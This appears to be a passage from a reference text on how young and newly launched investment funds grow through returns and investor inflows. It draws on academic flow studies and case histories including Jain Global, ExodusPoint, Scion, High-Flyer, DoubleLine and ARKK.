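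Part of the quick response may also come from inflows raising returns. Ahoniemi and Jylhä (2011), in *Flows, Price Pressure, and Hedge Fund Returns*, found that funds with large inflows had higher returns in the month the money arrived. When a fund spends new money on assets it already owns, its purchases push up their prices. The higher return attracts more money, and the fund buys again. The gains take almost two years to reverse fully. Part of a young fund's record in a thinly traded market can therefore come from its own inflows, and investors who arrive late bear the losses when the gains reverse.

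Average inflows don't show how widely funds differ. Lim and colleagues found that new money added 53.6% to the average fund's assets each year but only 3.8% to the median fund's. Most funds attracted very little, while a few attracted several times their existing assets.

New hedge funds seem to earn more than old ones. Aggarwal and Jorion (2010), in *The performance of emerging hedge funds and managers*, found strong evidence that funds outperform in their first two to three years, perhaps because they are small and nimble and their managers have much to gain. According to a summary by CXO Advisory, 923 funds that opened between 1996 and 2006 beat comparable funds by 2.71% a year in their first two years and by 0.38% a year after that. Both strong and weak early performance tended to persist for up to five years.

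An allocator who insists on a three-year record will therefore miss most of the average newcomer's advantage. But 2.71% is small compared with the main error in such data. Many funds join a database only after a good start and then add their earlier returns, while those with a bad start never join. According to CXO Advisory, this inflates new funds' returns by about 5% a year in the first three years. Aggarwal and Jorion corrected for it, but an allocator who searches a database without doing so will see newcomers who look much better than they are.

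Getmansky (2005), in *The Life Cycle of Hedge Funds*, found that 7.1% of hedge funds were liquidated each year. At that rate, almost a third would be gone after five years. Inflows that followed a single fund's performance made it more likely to survive, but when investors put money into a whole category that had done well, funds in that category became more likely to fail.

### Yearly growth of a top-decile young fund

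These estimates can be turned into a growth rate for a fund whose return is in the top tenth.

Sirri and Tufano's equation gives the lowest figure, an inflow of 30% of assets for a $50m stock fund ranked at the 95th percentile, the middle of the top tenth. This assumes average fees and volatility, and a year when the fund's category as a whole attracts no money. The 30% is a baseline of 25%, minus 19 points for size, 5 for volatility and 5 for fees, plus 34 for rank. The same fund with a middling rank would attract almost nothing.

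Ben-David and colleagues found that five-star funds took in more than 75% of their initial assets over a typical two years, or about 32% a year compounded. Sirri and Tufano's estimate is close to this, which is encouraging because they used a different method and data from mostly different decades. But both estimates cover funds of all ages, so they are probably too low for young funds.

Berk and Green's model accounts for a fund's age. With their numbers, the top tenth of new funds beat the benchmark by about 17% on average. That would attract inflows equal to about 100% of a fund's assets after its first year and 80% after its third. The 80% figure is more reliable because they compared the model with real funds of about that age.

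A top-decile hedge fund return would be 25 percentage points above average if yearly returns varied across funds with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Lim and colleagues estimate that every 10 points above average brings a new fund inflows equal to 40% of its assets over two years, so a 25-point lead would bring in 100%, about half of it in the first year. If the fund repeated the result in its second year, it would receive the remaining inflows from the first result as well as new inflows from the second. Together these would equal 78% to 100% of assets that year, depending on how much the fund's age had already weakened the response to returns.

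| Basis of the estimate | Fund | New money in a year, as a share of assets |
|---|---|---|
| Sirri and Tufano's equation | $50m stock fund of any age | 30% |
| Ben-David and colleagues' average | Five-star stock fund of any age | 32% |
| Berk and Green's model | Mutual fund after its third year | 80% |
| Berk and Green's model | Mutual fund after its first year | 100% |
| Lim and colleagues' estimate | Hedge fund in its first year | 50% |
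| Lim and colleagues' estimate | Hedge fund in its second good year | 78% to 100% |

A reasonable central estimate of a young fund's inflows is about 75% a year. The next table applies this rate to a $20m hedge fund that returns 35% a year after fees.

| Yearly inflow, share of assets | Total yearly growth | Assets after three years | Years to reach $1bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | $49m | 13.0 |
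| 30% | 65% | $90m | 7.8 |
| 75% | 110% | $185m | 5.3 |
| 100% | 135% | $260m | 4.6 |

At the central rate, outside money cuts the time needed to reach $1bn by more than half, but it still takes over five years, and the manager has to stay in the top tenth throughout. Luck alone would keep about one fund in 1,000 there for three years running, so the studies contain few examples of how investors respond to such a run. The inflows it attracts could be much larger than the sum of those that follow three separate good years.

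Percentages are also a poor guide for very small funds. Allocators set minimum investments and cap the share of a fund they will own, so these funds tend to grow in jumps, some far larger than 100%, with long gaps between them.

### Trading costs and the most profitable size

The table assumes that the fund goes on earning 35% however large it becomes. In practice, its own orders would get in the way.

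Suppose a manager believes a stock is 2% too cheap. An order for $100,000 can probably be filled at about the current price. An order for $10m may exhaust the shares on offer at that price, so the manager has to pay more for the rest and accept a lower price when selling later. If these two effects together cost 1.5%, they remove three-quarters of the expected profit. Other traders may notice the buying and raise the price further.

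In Berk and Green's numerical version, doubling the fund doubles the cost of each dollar traded, so total costs are a constant *a* multiplied by the square of the fund's size:

*yearly profit above the benchmark = skill × size − a × size²*

This profit is greatest when

*size = skill ÷ (2 × a)*

Suppose a manager can beat the benchmark by 20% on a very small amount and loses 2 percentage points to trading costs at $100m. With sizes in millions of dollars, *a* is 0.0002 and the best size is 0.20 ÷ 0.0004, or $500m.

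| Size | Return above benchmark, before fees | Yearly profit above benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| $100m | 18% | $18.0m |
| $250m | 15% | $37.5m |
| $500m | 10% | $50.0m |
| $750m | 5% | $37.5m |
| $1,000m | 0% | $0 |

The first $100m earns $18m a year. Growing from $500m to $750m reduces annual earnings by $12.5m, even though the fund still beats its benchmark. At the best size, trading costs use up exactly half of the manager's original advantage. The percentage return is much lower than at $100m, but the manager makes almost three times as much money.

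If the fee is 1.5% of assets, investors would keep adding money beyond $500m, because they still gain from investing until the fund reaches $925m. At that size, trading costs use up 18.5 of the 20 percentage points and the fee uses up the rest. The manager would then collect only $13.9m a year. Closing the fund at $500m and raising the fee to 10% would bring in $50m. The manager could also collect $50m by keeping the 1.5% fee, accepting $3.3bn and putting all but $500m of it into the benchmark, although clients who noticed might object. A manager with $500m of their own could earn the same $50m without clients.

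The best size depends heavily on how fast trading costs rise. Traders often assume that the cost per dollar grows with the square root of the order, so quadrupling an order only doubles the cost per dollar. If a fund again loses 2 percentage points at $100m, its most profitable size under this rule is $4.4bn instead of $500m. At $4.4bn, its yearly profit is nearly $300m, and trading costs take two-thirds of the original advantage. A manager who has only run $100m can't easily tell which rule applies, because both give the same cost at that size and similar costs nearby.

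Trading more often also raises costs. If replacing the whole portfolio costs 0.05% of the fund, a manager who does so on each of 250 trading days loses 12.5% a year, while one who does so monthly loses 0.6%. Strategies with very high Sharpe ratios often trade quickly, because making many small bets steadies returns. As a result, the managers who can prove their skill soonest often have the least capacity for outside capital.

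Managers have reasons to grow past the best size. Lim and colleagues estimate that when an average fund earns one more dollar for its investors, the manager gets 17 cents directly, from performance fees and their own stake, and another 57 cents from future fees on a larger fund. For new funds, the gain from future fees is about seven times the direct gain.

Some evidence suggests that inflows hurt returns. Goyal, Wahal and Jeffrey Busse followed 6,260 institutional portfolios from 1991 to 2004. The best managers of US stocks stayed ahead for up to a year and attracted money from pension funds. Their excess returns fell sharply in the year after the money arrived, but much the same would have happened if they had been lucky earlier and no longer were. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare equally successful managers who did and did not receive new money.

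### A record that was closed to outsiders

The best-known fund to turn money away is Medallion, run by Renaissance Technologies, the quantitative firm James Simons founded. The fund opened in 1988, stopped taking new outside investors in 1993 and had paid out the remaining ones by about 2005. Since then it has invested mainly for the firm's current and former staff. From 1988 to 2018 it reportedly averaged returns of about 66% a year before fees and 39% after.

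Any allocator would have wanted to invest in a fund with that record, but Renaissance held Medallion to roughly $10bn for many years by regularly paying out the profits. Had it been able to reinvest them at 66%, $10bn would have become $126bn in five years. The payouts strongly suggest that the strategy could not use much more money than it had, in which case each dollar from a client would have displaced a dollar of the staff's.

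Medallion also charged high fees for its scarce capacity, eventually reaching 5% of assets and 44% of profits, several times today's averages. In Berk and Green's terms, Renaissance profited from its skill by charging more instead of managing more money. Because Medallion refused new money, its returns stayed high for decades, whereas open funds in the model lose their advantage as investors add money.

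Renaissance does manage money for outsiders in other funds, which trade more slowly, hold far more money and have had much lower returns. Medallion's reputation no doubt helped to sell these funds, even though clients could not invest in the strategy that earned it.

Studies of inflows don't measure the demand for funds that are closed to new money, because such a fund shows no inflow after a brilliant year, however many investors would like to get in. The measured response of inflows to the very highest returns therefore understates demand, and great managers may be able to raise much more money than they want.

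Outside money is most useful to such a manager early on. At 66% a year, with no fees or withdrawals, $10m of personal savings would take almost 14 years to grow to $10bn. Clients can supply much of the difference while the manager's own fortune is still small. Medallion accepted new clients for its first five years.

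## Billion-dollar launches by managers who were already known

A few managers raise more than $1bn before their new firm starts trading. In *Fewer Big Hedge Funds Debut as Multistrats Scoop Up Talent* (2025), Bloomberg expected only two to do so in 2025, when HFR counted 561 launches. Hedgeweek reports 12 launches of that size in 2005 and one in the first nine months of 2026.

Investors in these funds still vet the manager, but they do it before the fund opens. The founder resigns, waits out any restrictions in the old contract, hires a team and meets potential investors. Those who agree to invest sign commitments to supply up to a set sum when the manager asks for it.

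Commitments can build up quickly. Paul Goldschmid spent nearly two decades at the hedge fund firm King Street before founding Harvey Capital, a credit fund. Hedgeweek's *Ex-King Street partner preps for launch of new $1bn hedge fund* put Harvey's commitments at $500m in June 2025, with a launch due in the fourth quarter. Hedgeweek's *Harvey Capital raises $1.8bn in credit-focused hedge fund launch* later put the total above $1.8bn. Most of that money came in before Harvey had any returns.

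### The largest launches

Institutional Investor's *Mega Hedge Fund Launches Are Rare — and Don’t Ensure Lasting Success* covers most of the older launches in the table. The figures for Taula come from Advisor Perspectives, and those for 2026 come from two Hedgeweek articles, *Ex-Coatue stock picker raises $2.5bn for NX1 Capital debut* (2026) and *Former Sequoia investor raises over $1bn for new tech hedge fund*. Hedgeweek's *Ones to Watch 2025* (2025), a list of 20 new firms, gives Atlantic Wolf's capital as £3bn, but the list seems to use pound signs for dollar amounts.

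| Firm and start date | Sum raised | Founder and earlier post | Months from leaving to first trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExodusPoint, June 2018 | $8bn | Michael Gelband, head of fixed income at Millennium | at least 14 |
| Convexity, 2005 | $6.3bn | Jack Meyer, head of Harvard's endowment | under 12 |
| Jain Global, July 2024 | $5.3bn | Bobby Jain, co-chief investment officer at Millennium | about 12 |
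| Taula, June 2024 | $5bn | Diego Megia, senior trader at Millennium | – |
| Key Square, about 2015 | $4.5bn | Scott Bessent, chief investment officer at Soros | – |
| Eton Park, 2004 | $3.5bn | Eric Mindich, partner at Goldman Sachs | – |
| Freestone Grove, late 2023 | $3.5bn | Todd Barker, head of a stock-picking unit at Citadel | – |
| Atlantic Wolf, 2025 | about $3bn | Aaron Weiner, partner at Coatue | – |
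| NX1, January 2026 | $2.5bn | Daniel Senft, senior stock-picker at Coatue | – |
| Harvey, late 2025 | over $1.8bn | Paul Goldschmid, partner at King Street | at least 3 |
| Augnition, October 2026 | over $1bn | Jeff Wang, head of global equities at Sequoia | – |

A dash means the launch coverage gives no departure date. Gelband and Jain each spent about a year or more between jobs, which is longer than the 7.5 months that managers in AIMA's survey needed to turn a first meeting into an investment. But a long gap doesn't guarantee a large fund. Connie Lee left the investment firm Tiger Global in 2023 and opened Felis Advantage in March 2026 with $150m.

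Some of these sums depend heavily on one investor. Millennium supplied $3bn of Taula's $5bn and all of Atlantic Wolf's capital, so only Taula's other $2bn is evidence of demand from a range of investors. NX1 raised its $2.5bn from foundations, endowments and technology entrepreneurs, without a seed investor or a revenue-sharing deal.

Counting commitments also makes a fund look larger than it is at launch. Augnition began trading with at least $570m, about 45% of it from insiders. Outside investors had put in roughly $310m by the first day, less than a third of the total reported in headlines.

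### Jain Global

Jain spent more than 20 years at the bank Credit Suisse and then seven at Millennium, where he shared the top investment job with the founder, Izzy Englander. He left in June 2023 and set out to raise between $8bn and $10bn, which could have made his fund the largest hedge fund launch ever. He wanted hundreds of staff trading half a dozen strategies from the first day, whereas most multistrategy firms start with one or two and add others over time.

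Many investors stayed away from Jain's fund. Some were sceptical of the plan and others were short of cash because private equity funds were paying out little, according to The Star's *Jain’s new hedge fund spawns fans, doubters*, which is based on interviews with about two dozen people. An agreement with Millennium also kept Jain from approaching the firm's clients until 2024.

In January 2024 he cut the target to between $5bn and $6bn and offered lower fees. Investors who committed at least $250m that month would pay 10% of profits, down from 18%. Those who committed less would pay 13% or 15%. An investor who got the largest discount on $250m would save $2m in a year when the fund gained 10%. Clients also got the right to invest more later, and could withdraw their money three years after the firm drew it. Some rivals made clients wait as long as five years.

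The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, a sovereign wealth fund, eventually put about $1bn into Jain's fund, nearly a fifth of the total. Banks including Morgan Stanley and UBS offered the fund to their wealthy clients, and pension funds and endowments also invested. Clients told reporters that they were betting on Jain himself. Several investors declined and said they would wait at least a year to see whether he could deliver, so some investors wanted a new record even from a manager this well known.

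Jain Global opened on July 1, 2024, with $5.3bn in commitments and 215 staff, 42 of them portfolio managers. It planned to draw the money over a year but took about 20 months to invest it all, because it first had to hire enough traders. By the start of 2025 it had invested only about $2bn. Its regulatory filing that April showed $19bn of investments, including those bought with borrowed money, according to eFinancialCareers.

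Jain Global's fund gained about 0.5% in its first six months. Hedgeweek's *Jain Global trails established peers in first year* (2025) put its first twelve-month return at just over 2.7%, while Citadel and Millennium each made more than 9%. The fund returned 3.7% in 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Jain's Multistrategy Hedge Fund Up 3.7% in First Full Year* (2026). That was slightly less than US Treasury bills paid, so the record was no evidence of skill after costs.

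The trading went much better than this. Hedgeweek's *High start-up costs weigh on Jain Global’s returns* reports about $750m of trading profits in 2025, of which investors kept only a quarter. Multistrategy funds usually charge their clients for all of their running costs, and Jain Global was paying for a full-sized firm while much of its money sat unused. Its invested capital rose from about $2bn to $5bn during the year and probably averaged about $3.75bn, which would make the profit before costs about 20%. Investors at mature firms keep closer to 40% of profits. On those terms, and with all the money invested, the same trading would have earned investors about 8%, which is still below Millennium's 10.5% but much closer to it.

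In February 2026 the Singaporean sovereign wealth fund GIC reportedly asked Jain Global for $250m back, according to Caproasia's *United States 3-Year Old $6 Billion Hedge Fund Jain Global* (2026).

On April 27, 2026, Mackenzie of Reuters confirmed through people familiar with the matter that Jain Global would return all of its investors' cash and manage money only for Millennium. Both firms declined to comment. Hedgeweek's *Jain Global made $1.8bn before switching to Millennium capital* reported that Millennium would replace more than $5bn of outside money, which investors would get back by the end of September. Those investors had made 8.4% after costs in a little over two years. One smaller fund, which takes on credit risk from banks, kept its outside clients. *Hedge fund Jain Global made two big equities hires in London* (Butcher, 2026) reported that by October the main switch was complete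 and the firm was hiring again.

Jain Global had finished investing its original capital only about two months before the April announcement, so its backers never saw a full year of results from the fully invested fund they had agreed to pay for.

Jain now has a larger and perhaps steadier source of capital, but it all comes from one client, his former employer. The change also unsettled his staff. The stock-picking unit lost at least four portfolio managers in roughly the first month, according to Hedgeweek's *Jain Global equities unit faces uncertainty as Millennium partnership progresses*.

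### ExodusPoint and the older giants

ExodusPoint started just as slowly. It made 0.57% in its first half-year and 6.8% in 2019, its first full year. eFinancialCareers' *ExodusPoint's lessons for Jain Global* reports that investors withdrew more than $400m in 2022 and another $1bn later, and that the firm went from 108 portfolio managers to 81. It then returned 11.3% in 2024 and 18.4% in 2025, ahead of Millennium's 10.5% and Citadel's 10.2%.

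Gelband had run fixed income at Millennium, and about three-quarters of ExodusPoint's risk is now in fixed income. The firm's stock-trading business struggled for years. His earlier record seems to have predicted his performance in fixed income well, but not his ability to build a business in other fields.

Gelband's name brought ExodusPoint $8bn before its first trade, but the firm had only about $12bn at the end of 2025. The returns known for six of its eight calendar years would have turned the original $8bn into about $13.5bn without any deposits or withdrawals. Unless it lost heavily in the other two years, more money has left the firm since the launch than has come in, even though it raised $3bn in 2020. Its record has been too uneven to attract more money than investors withdrew.

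Three older launches ended worse:

- Meyer's Convexity grew from $6.3bn to $14bn by early 2014, fell to $4.3bn by the end of 2017 and announced its closure in 2019.
- Mindich's Eton Park also reached $14bn at its peak. After losses, it returned all outside money in 2017.
- Bessent's Key Square peaked at about $5bn and had $577m left at the end of 2023. The fund lost money in four of the five years from 2017 to 2021, then did very well for three years, too late to keep most of its investors.

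All of these firms lasted more than five years, as most billion-dollar launches do, according to Goldman's figures. Starting with so much capital gave them time to recover from mistakes that would have closed a small fund. Over a decade or so, however, investors judged them on their new records.

### New funds inside established firms

In spring 2026 Bill Ackman's firm, Pershing Square, listed a new fund on the New York Stock Exchange and raised $5bn for it. The fund had no returns of its own. BriefGlance's *Ackman's $5B Fund Debuts to Cool Reception Amid Global Interest* reports that its parent made 2,600% after fees from 2004 to 2025, which is about 16% a year.

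Ackman raised $5bn on the strength of a 22-year record, a fifth of the $25bn he had targeted two years earlier. South (2026), in *Bill Ackman’s ‘Influencer Hedge Fund’ IPO Tanks 18% on Day 1*, reports that investors demanded steep discounts before they would buy. The shares cost $50 in the offering and closed at $41 on the first day. Shareholders leave a listed fund like this one by selling to someone else, so the fund keeps the $5bn even when its shares fall.

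A firm's reputation can outweigh its recent results. Arini, a London credit firm, raised $1.5bn for a credit strategy while its main fund was losing money, according to Hedgeweek's *Arini raises $1.5bn for credit strategy despite flagship fund loss*. By that October, after the raise, the main fund was down more than 21% for the year. Credit investors may instead have seen the two strategies as separate bets, or liked the lower prices that had caused the losses.

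The largest established firms are offered more money than they can use. Millennium asked investors for $20bn in 2026 and received commitments of more than $30bn, according to Hedgeweek's *Millennium’s $20bn capital raise attracts more than $30bn of investor demand*. Millennium accepted about $22bn, roughly nine times the net inflow to all firms below $1bn in the first nine months of the year. At about the same time, Jain was returning his investors' money. Many of those investors presumably still wanted a multistrategy fund, but one with a longer record.

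### What the investors were buying

Investors backed these launches because they had already seen skill, or at least signs of it, elsewhere. Wang led Sequoia's global equities business for a decade and says it returned 17% a year while its assets grew from $600m to $9bn. Returns alone would have turned $600m into about $2.9bn, so investors had already trusted him with billions of new money before he left.

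At a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, ten years of returns at an old firm are almost enough to show skill, but three years at a new one are far too few. The usual tests still apply to the older record. Large US technology stocks rose about as fast as Wang's portfolio over a similar period, so his 17% a year may have come more from the sector than from his skill. But investors also learned that he could run $9bn without the returns collapsing, which they couldn't have learned from a record on $20m.

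Jain, by contrast, had built his record as Millennium's co-chief investment officer, deciding how much capital to give other people's trading teams and helping the firm enter new strategies. The firm's assets doubled to about $60bn in his seven years there. Outsiders can't tell how much of that growth was due to him, to Englander or to the firm's thousands of other employees. Investors could ask people who had worked with him, and Jain let investors meet his portfolio managers and business heads, many of whom had records of their own from earlier jobs. Some backers said the team impressed them, while some investors who stayed out complained that the hires included no stars.

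A manager's old record may not carry over to a new firm. Harvard's endowment gained 16.1% a year under Meyer from 1990 to 2005, and his hedge fund, Convexity, returned far less. A university can hold illiquid investments for decades without facing client withdrawals, whereas Convexity had to keep its investors happy. A trader who leaves Millennium likewise loses its data, risk systems and cheap borrowing. Allocators have to guess how much of the old returns the founder can repeat, and the new fund's first years gradually give them evidence.

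Managers usually raise much less than $1bn on the strength of a good past employer. The *Ones to Watch* report claims that most alumni of firms like Millennium can raise that much on reputation alone, but its own list suggests otherwise. Three managers on the list were starting with about $200m each: Robert Bonte-Friedheim, a former Millennium portfolio manager; Terrence Matthews, who had managed credit at Millennium and another multistrategy firm; and Paul Podolsky, who had spent more than 15 years at Bridgewater. That is more than most new funds start with, but a small fraction of what the founders in the table raised.

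Investors seem to give less weight to research when no famous employer is behind it. The list includes Sectional Capital, which three academics were setting up to use a new method of choosing stocks. In published simulations, the method's Sharpe ratio was more than twice that of standard models. The founders were reportedly in advanced talks with institutions, but the list gives no amount.

### Launches that never happened

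The list of successes is also misleading because funds that fail to open are seldom documented. *Ones to Watch* reported in 2025 that Libero Capital, a firm Geoffrey Lauprete planned and then dropped, had secured about $1bn from Paloma Partners. Hedgeweek's later account mentions only talks. A count of billion-dollar launches based on the 2025 list would have included a firm that never traded.

Other attempts end before anyone reports them. Kelly Granat spent two decades at the hedge fund firm Lone Pine and rose to co-chief investment officer. People in the industry thought she could raise a great deal of money on her own, but she took a job at Atreides Management instead. Counts of failed launches don't include her decision, or managers who approached a few allocators, were politely turned down and stayed where they were.

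Launches that raise less than planned are easier to miss than closures. Jain's halved target became public because reporters had followed him for a year, and Ackman's because he was selling shares to the public. A less prominent founder who hoped for $2bn and got $400m can announce a successful $400m launch without mentioning the original target. The average of about $4bn across the 11 launches in the table is therefore a poor guide to what a respected manager should expect to raise after resigning.

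## Managers who grew on a new record of their own

Managers without a famous past usually start with their own savings and money from family and a few contacts. Ken Griffin founded Citadel, now one of the largest hedge fund firms, with $4.6m in 1990, and his grandmother was one of the first investors, according to Fortune's *Ken Griffin*.

### Three private funds that started small

Most of Griffin's $4.6m came from Frank Meyer, a professional investor who founded Glenwood, according to Quartr's *Citadel*. The fund gained 43% in 1991, its first full year, and 40% in 1992. Those returns alone would have turned $4.6m into $9.2m. At 40% a year, the fund would have needed 16 years to reach $1bn without new money from clients.

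Michael Burry started Scion Capital in late 2000 with a little over $1m, some of it from his mother and brothers. By the end of 2004 he was running $600m and turning money away, according to Michael Lewis's account, which Value Investing World (2010) excerpted. One early backer told Lewis that Burry was the only person they had ever found on the internet, cold-called and given money. Burry had written about stocks online, so this backer could judge his reasoning as well as his returns.

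Scion had excellent returns when most investors were losing money. Hedge Fund Alpha lists a gain of 44.7% after fees in 2001, when the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell 11.9%, and 13.1% in 2002, when the index fell 22.1%. Scion made 40.8% in 2003 and 8.9% in 2004. Investors can more easily notice a fund that rises two years in a row while the market falls, and its gains are harder to attribute to a rising market.

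Burry could probably have raised much more, and one person Lewis quotes thought he could have been running many billions. In 2007 his bet against the US housing market made 138.3% for his investors, and he closed Scion the next year. *Does Michael Burry Get Value Investing... or AI?* (Ren, 2025) reports that his later firm also decided to return outside money in November 2025.

High-Flyer, a Chinese quantitative firm, grew much larger. Liang Wenfeng, who later created the AI company DeepSeek, set it up in 2015 with a team with no background at overseas hedge funds, according to High-Flyer. The firm made its first live stock trade chosen by a deep-learning model in October 2016, and by the end of 2017 it used AI models in almost all its strategies. Its assets passed 10bn yuan (about $1.4bn) in 2019 and 100bn yuan in 2021, according to ChainCatcher.

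A boom in quantitative funds helped High-Flyer, whose clients were evidently attracted by the fashion for such funds as well as by the firm's own record. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the assets of quantitative funds in China had grown about fivefold in two years, to $219bn. High-Flyer's assets grew about tenfold over roughly the same period, so its share of the market roughly doubled. About 25 quantitative firms in China passed 10bn yuan in assets in 2021, according to Shen and Li (2022).

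High-Flyer's growth soon became a problem, and it stopped taking new money in 2021 after its assets had risen by 30bn yuan that year. If it had about 100bn yuan by then, it would have started the year with about 70bn. One of its main stock funds gained 21.9% in the first nine months. If all its products had done as well, returns would have added about 15bn yuan and clients the other 15bn.

In the last quarter of 2021 that fund lost 13.1%, while the index it was supposed to beat gained 3.6%. High-Flyer apologised to investors and blamed sudden shifts in market sentiment and crowded trades in a sector that was growing too fast. The head of another Chinese fund firm told Shen and Li that fast trading could produce excellent results for a small fund, but that after large sums arrive "the strategies no longer work". By then, almost all of China's largest quantitative firms had slowed their trading.

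High-Flyer then set up four funds in July 2022, each following a single industry, such as healthcare or new energy. 王 (2023), in *大胆创新还是“病急乱投医*, reported that their returns from launch to early February 2023 ranged from a loss of 17.4% to a gain of 1.2%. The main funds stayed closed. In early 2025, staff were still telling would-be clients that the firm had no plans to reopen them, according to 徐, in *从梁文锋到王琛*.

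Estimates of the firm's size since then are hard to reconcile. In February 2025 a member of its marketing department put its assets at just over 20bn yuan, according to Yicai Global (2025). Eleven months later, Hedgeweek's *High-Flyer posts 57% gain as China’s quant hedge funds outperform* (2026) gave more than 70bn yuan. A 57% return would have turned 20bn into only 31bn, and the firm was not taking new clients. The larger figure probably includes High-Flyer's own money and its staff's, which outsiders have long believed to be a large part of the total. In the summer of 2026, 徐 reported an industry estimate of perhaps 140bn yuan, while 虎嗅网's *梁文锋又要闷声融资500亿，旗下量化多只产品年内收益转负* (2026) still gave just over 70bn.

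Nine High-Flyer products with published returns each lost more than 20% in July 2026, and eight of them were then down for the year (李, 2026, *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%*). Clients who had asked to invest after the 57% gain in 2025 avoided these losses because the firm turned them away.

### Why public funds can grow faster

Scion and High-Flyer each took about four years to become large. Funds that anyone can buy have gathered far more money in far less time.

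A US mutual fund accepts money every business day at that day's valuation. An exchange-traded fund (ETF) trades all day, and when buyers want more shares than exist, large trading firms deliver cash or stocks to the fund in exchange for new shares. A buyer needs only a brokerage account and the price of a share, and can invest without meeting the manager, negotiating legal terms or waiting for the first of the month.

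Buyers of public funds also make fewer checks. The law sets rules for how such a fund values and safeguards its assets, so most buyers skip the operational due diligence that an allocator would do. They mostly skip the investment research too, and few people who put $5,000 into a fund ask how likely it is that its returns came from luck.

The size lock also disappears. If a million people invest $10,000 each, the fund raises $10bn and none of them owns more than a millionth of it.

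### DoubleLine: a known record, sold to everyone

The bond manager Jeffrey Gundlach was the best-known figure at the Los Angeles firm TCW until it forced him out in December 2009. The Los Angeles Times (2019) describes him as already a star when he and more than 40 colleagues left to start DoubleLine. His reputation places him with the famous founders of the previous section, but his firm is a useful comparison because it raised most of its early money through public funds, without minimum sizes or long vetting.

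DoubleLine opened its first two funds on April 6, 2010. The larger, which invests mostly in mortgage bonds, reached $1bn in assets in less than three months and was up 7.4%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gundlach’s DoubleLine bond fund hits $1 billion in assets* (2010). DoubleLine's funds took in $5.9bn in their first year. The research firm Strategic Insight found no new fund company in the past 25 years that had grown as fast, according to InvestmentNews' *Gundlach’s fast-growing startup sees nearly $6B in inflows in a year*.

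The flagship fund reached $10bn after 16 months. In its announcement, DoubleLine (2011) said the fund's main share class ranked first among 1,161 funds of its type over the previous year. A fund can advertise a one-year ranking as soon as it is a year old. DoubleLine already had $34bn in May 2012, almost a year before its flagship was old enough for a Morningstar star rating. Around then it was taking in $80m to $100m of new money a day, according to The Reformed Broker's *Roben Farzad's Jeffrey Gundlach Profile*.

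DoubleLine later benefited when Bill Gross, the most famous bond manager in the US, left its rival Pimco in September 2014. It took in a record $3bn the following January, Financial Advisor reported. By then DoubleLine had raised about $60bn, even though Morningstar had declared its flagship fund "not rateable", according to *Asset manager of the year*. Clients evidently cared more about Gundlach's reputation than about a Morningstar rating.

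Good returns continued, which is rarer. From 2010 to 2019 the flagship fund gained 5.9% a year, compared with 3.8% for its benchmark.

### ARK: most of the money came at the top

Cathie Wood had long experience at a large fund company but was little known to the public when she founded ARK Invest in 2014. Its flagship ETF, ARKK, buys shares in companies that Wood expects to benefit from new technology. The fund gained 87.4% in 2017 but averaged only $116m in assets that year, according to Morningstar's *ARKK*. It also turned three that year, so its age no longer deterred investors, but they did not rush in until 2020.

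ARKK gained 35.7% in 2019 and 152.5% in 2020. Lynch (2021) reported in *ARK Innovation Has Likely Been a Disappointment for Most Investors* that it was at one point taking in $1bn a week. More than half of the new money in 2020 came in the last three months of the year, including $3bn in December. ARKK's assets peaked at about $25.5bn in June 2021. The whole firm's assets, including money it managed outside its ETFs, grew from less than $12bn to about $80bn in the 12 months to February 2021, according to Morningstar's *Ill-prepared for major twist*.

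Investors add money late because they can react only to past returns. They also hear most about a fund after an extraordinary year, and such years rarely repeat. Lynch found that half of 18 funds that more than doubled in 2020 ranked in the bottom half of their category in 2021, as one would expect if the 2020 gains did not predict the next year's ranking.

A fund can report a gain even though its investors have lost money overall, if most of their money arrived late. For example, a $100m fund that gains 150% grows to $250m. If investors then add $1bn and the fund falls 25%, it ends with about $938m. The fund can truthfully report a gain of 87.5% over the whole period, but its investors have put in $1.1bn and lost about $162m of it.

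Much the same happened at ARKK. Over the five years to November 2021 the fund returned 41.3% a year, but Morningstar estimates that the average dollar in it earned only 9.9%. The fund then lost 67% in 2022. According to ARK Invest, it returned 14.5% a year over the ten years to July 2025 but lost 0.8% a year over the last five.

ARKK's investors were slow to leave in 2021, although investors can leave a public fund as easily as they enter it. The fund fell 25.2% in the three weeks to March 5 but still had a net inflow for the year, according to *ARK ETFs Erase 2021 Gains, Assets Hold* (2021). April was the first month of net withdrawals. In the third quarter investors took out $2.2bn, about 9% of the fund, according to S&P Global's *ETF Market Overview* (2021). That was less than they had put in during December 2020 alone.

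Exits can be much quicker. ARKK investors withdrew about $1bn in the month to July 17, 2026, leaving just under $6bn, according to Pensions & Investments' *ARKK* (2026). That was about a seventh of the fund. A public fund has to pay out within days, whereas a hedge fund with a lock-up or quarterly withdrawals would have had more time to sell. If a public fund owns large stakes in small companies, its own selling pushes their prices down further.

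### How much of the growth was new money?

The growth formula from the start of this reference can be rearranged to separate the two sources:

*investment gains = assets at the end − assets at the start − net inflow*

All three figures are available for ARKK, at least roughly. Morningstar's *These 15 Funds Cost Investors Billions Over the Past Decade* puts net inflow in 2020 and 2021 at $14.1bn. That was about 90% of the net inflow since the fund opened, so the total was about $15.7bn by late 2021. Investors had withdrawn about $2.2bn in the previous six months, so they must have put in a net $17.9bn or so by around the peak. Subtracting this from the peak of $25.5bn leaves $7.6bn of investment gains. New money therefore supplied about 70% of the growth, even in a fund that had more than doubled in a single year.

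Those gains did not last. Morningstar calculates that ARKK's shareholders lost $5.0bn over the ten years to the end of 2025, although the fund's return for the decade was positive.

Scion's yearly inflows aren't public, but its returns limit what they could have been. If its assets grew by the same factor every year, from $1.1m at the end of 2000 to $600m four years later, the formula gives the new money needed each year.

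| Year | Assets at start | Return after fees | Investment gain | New money | Assets at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | $1.1m | 44.7% | $0.5m | $3.7m | $5.3m |
| 2002 | $5.3m | 13.1% | $0.7m | $19.7m | $25.7m |
| 2003 | $25.7m | 40.8% | $10.5m | $87.9m | $124m |
| 2004 | $124m | 8.9% | $11.0m | $465m | $600m |

On this path, clients supplied 96% of the growth. But Burry was turning money away by the end of 2004, so more of their money may have come earlier. If clients had instead added the same amount each year, about $112m, they would have supplied 74% of the growth. The true share is probably between the two. Without new money, Scion would have had less than $3m.

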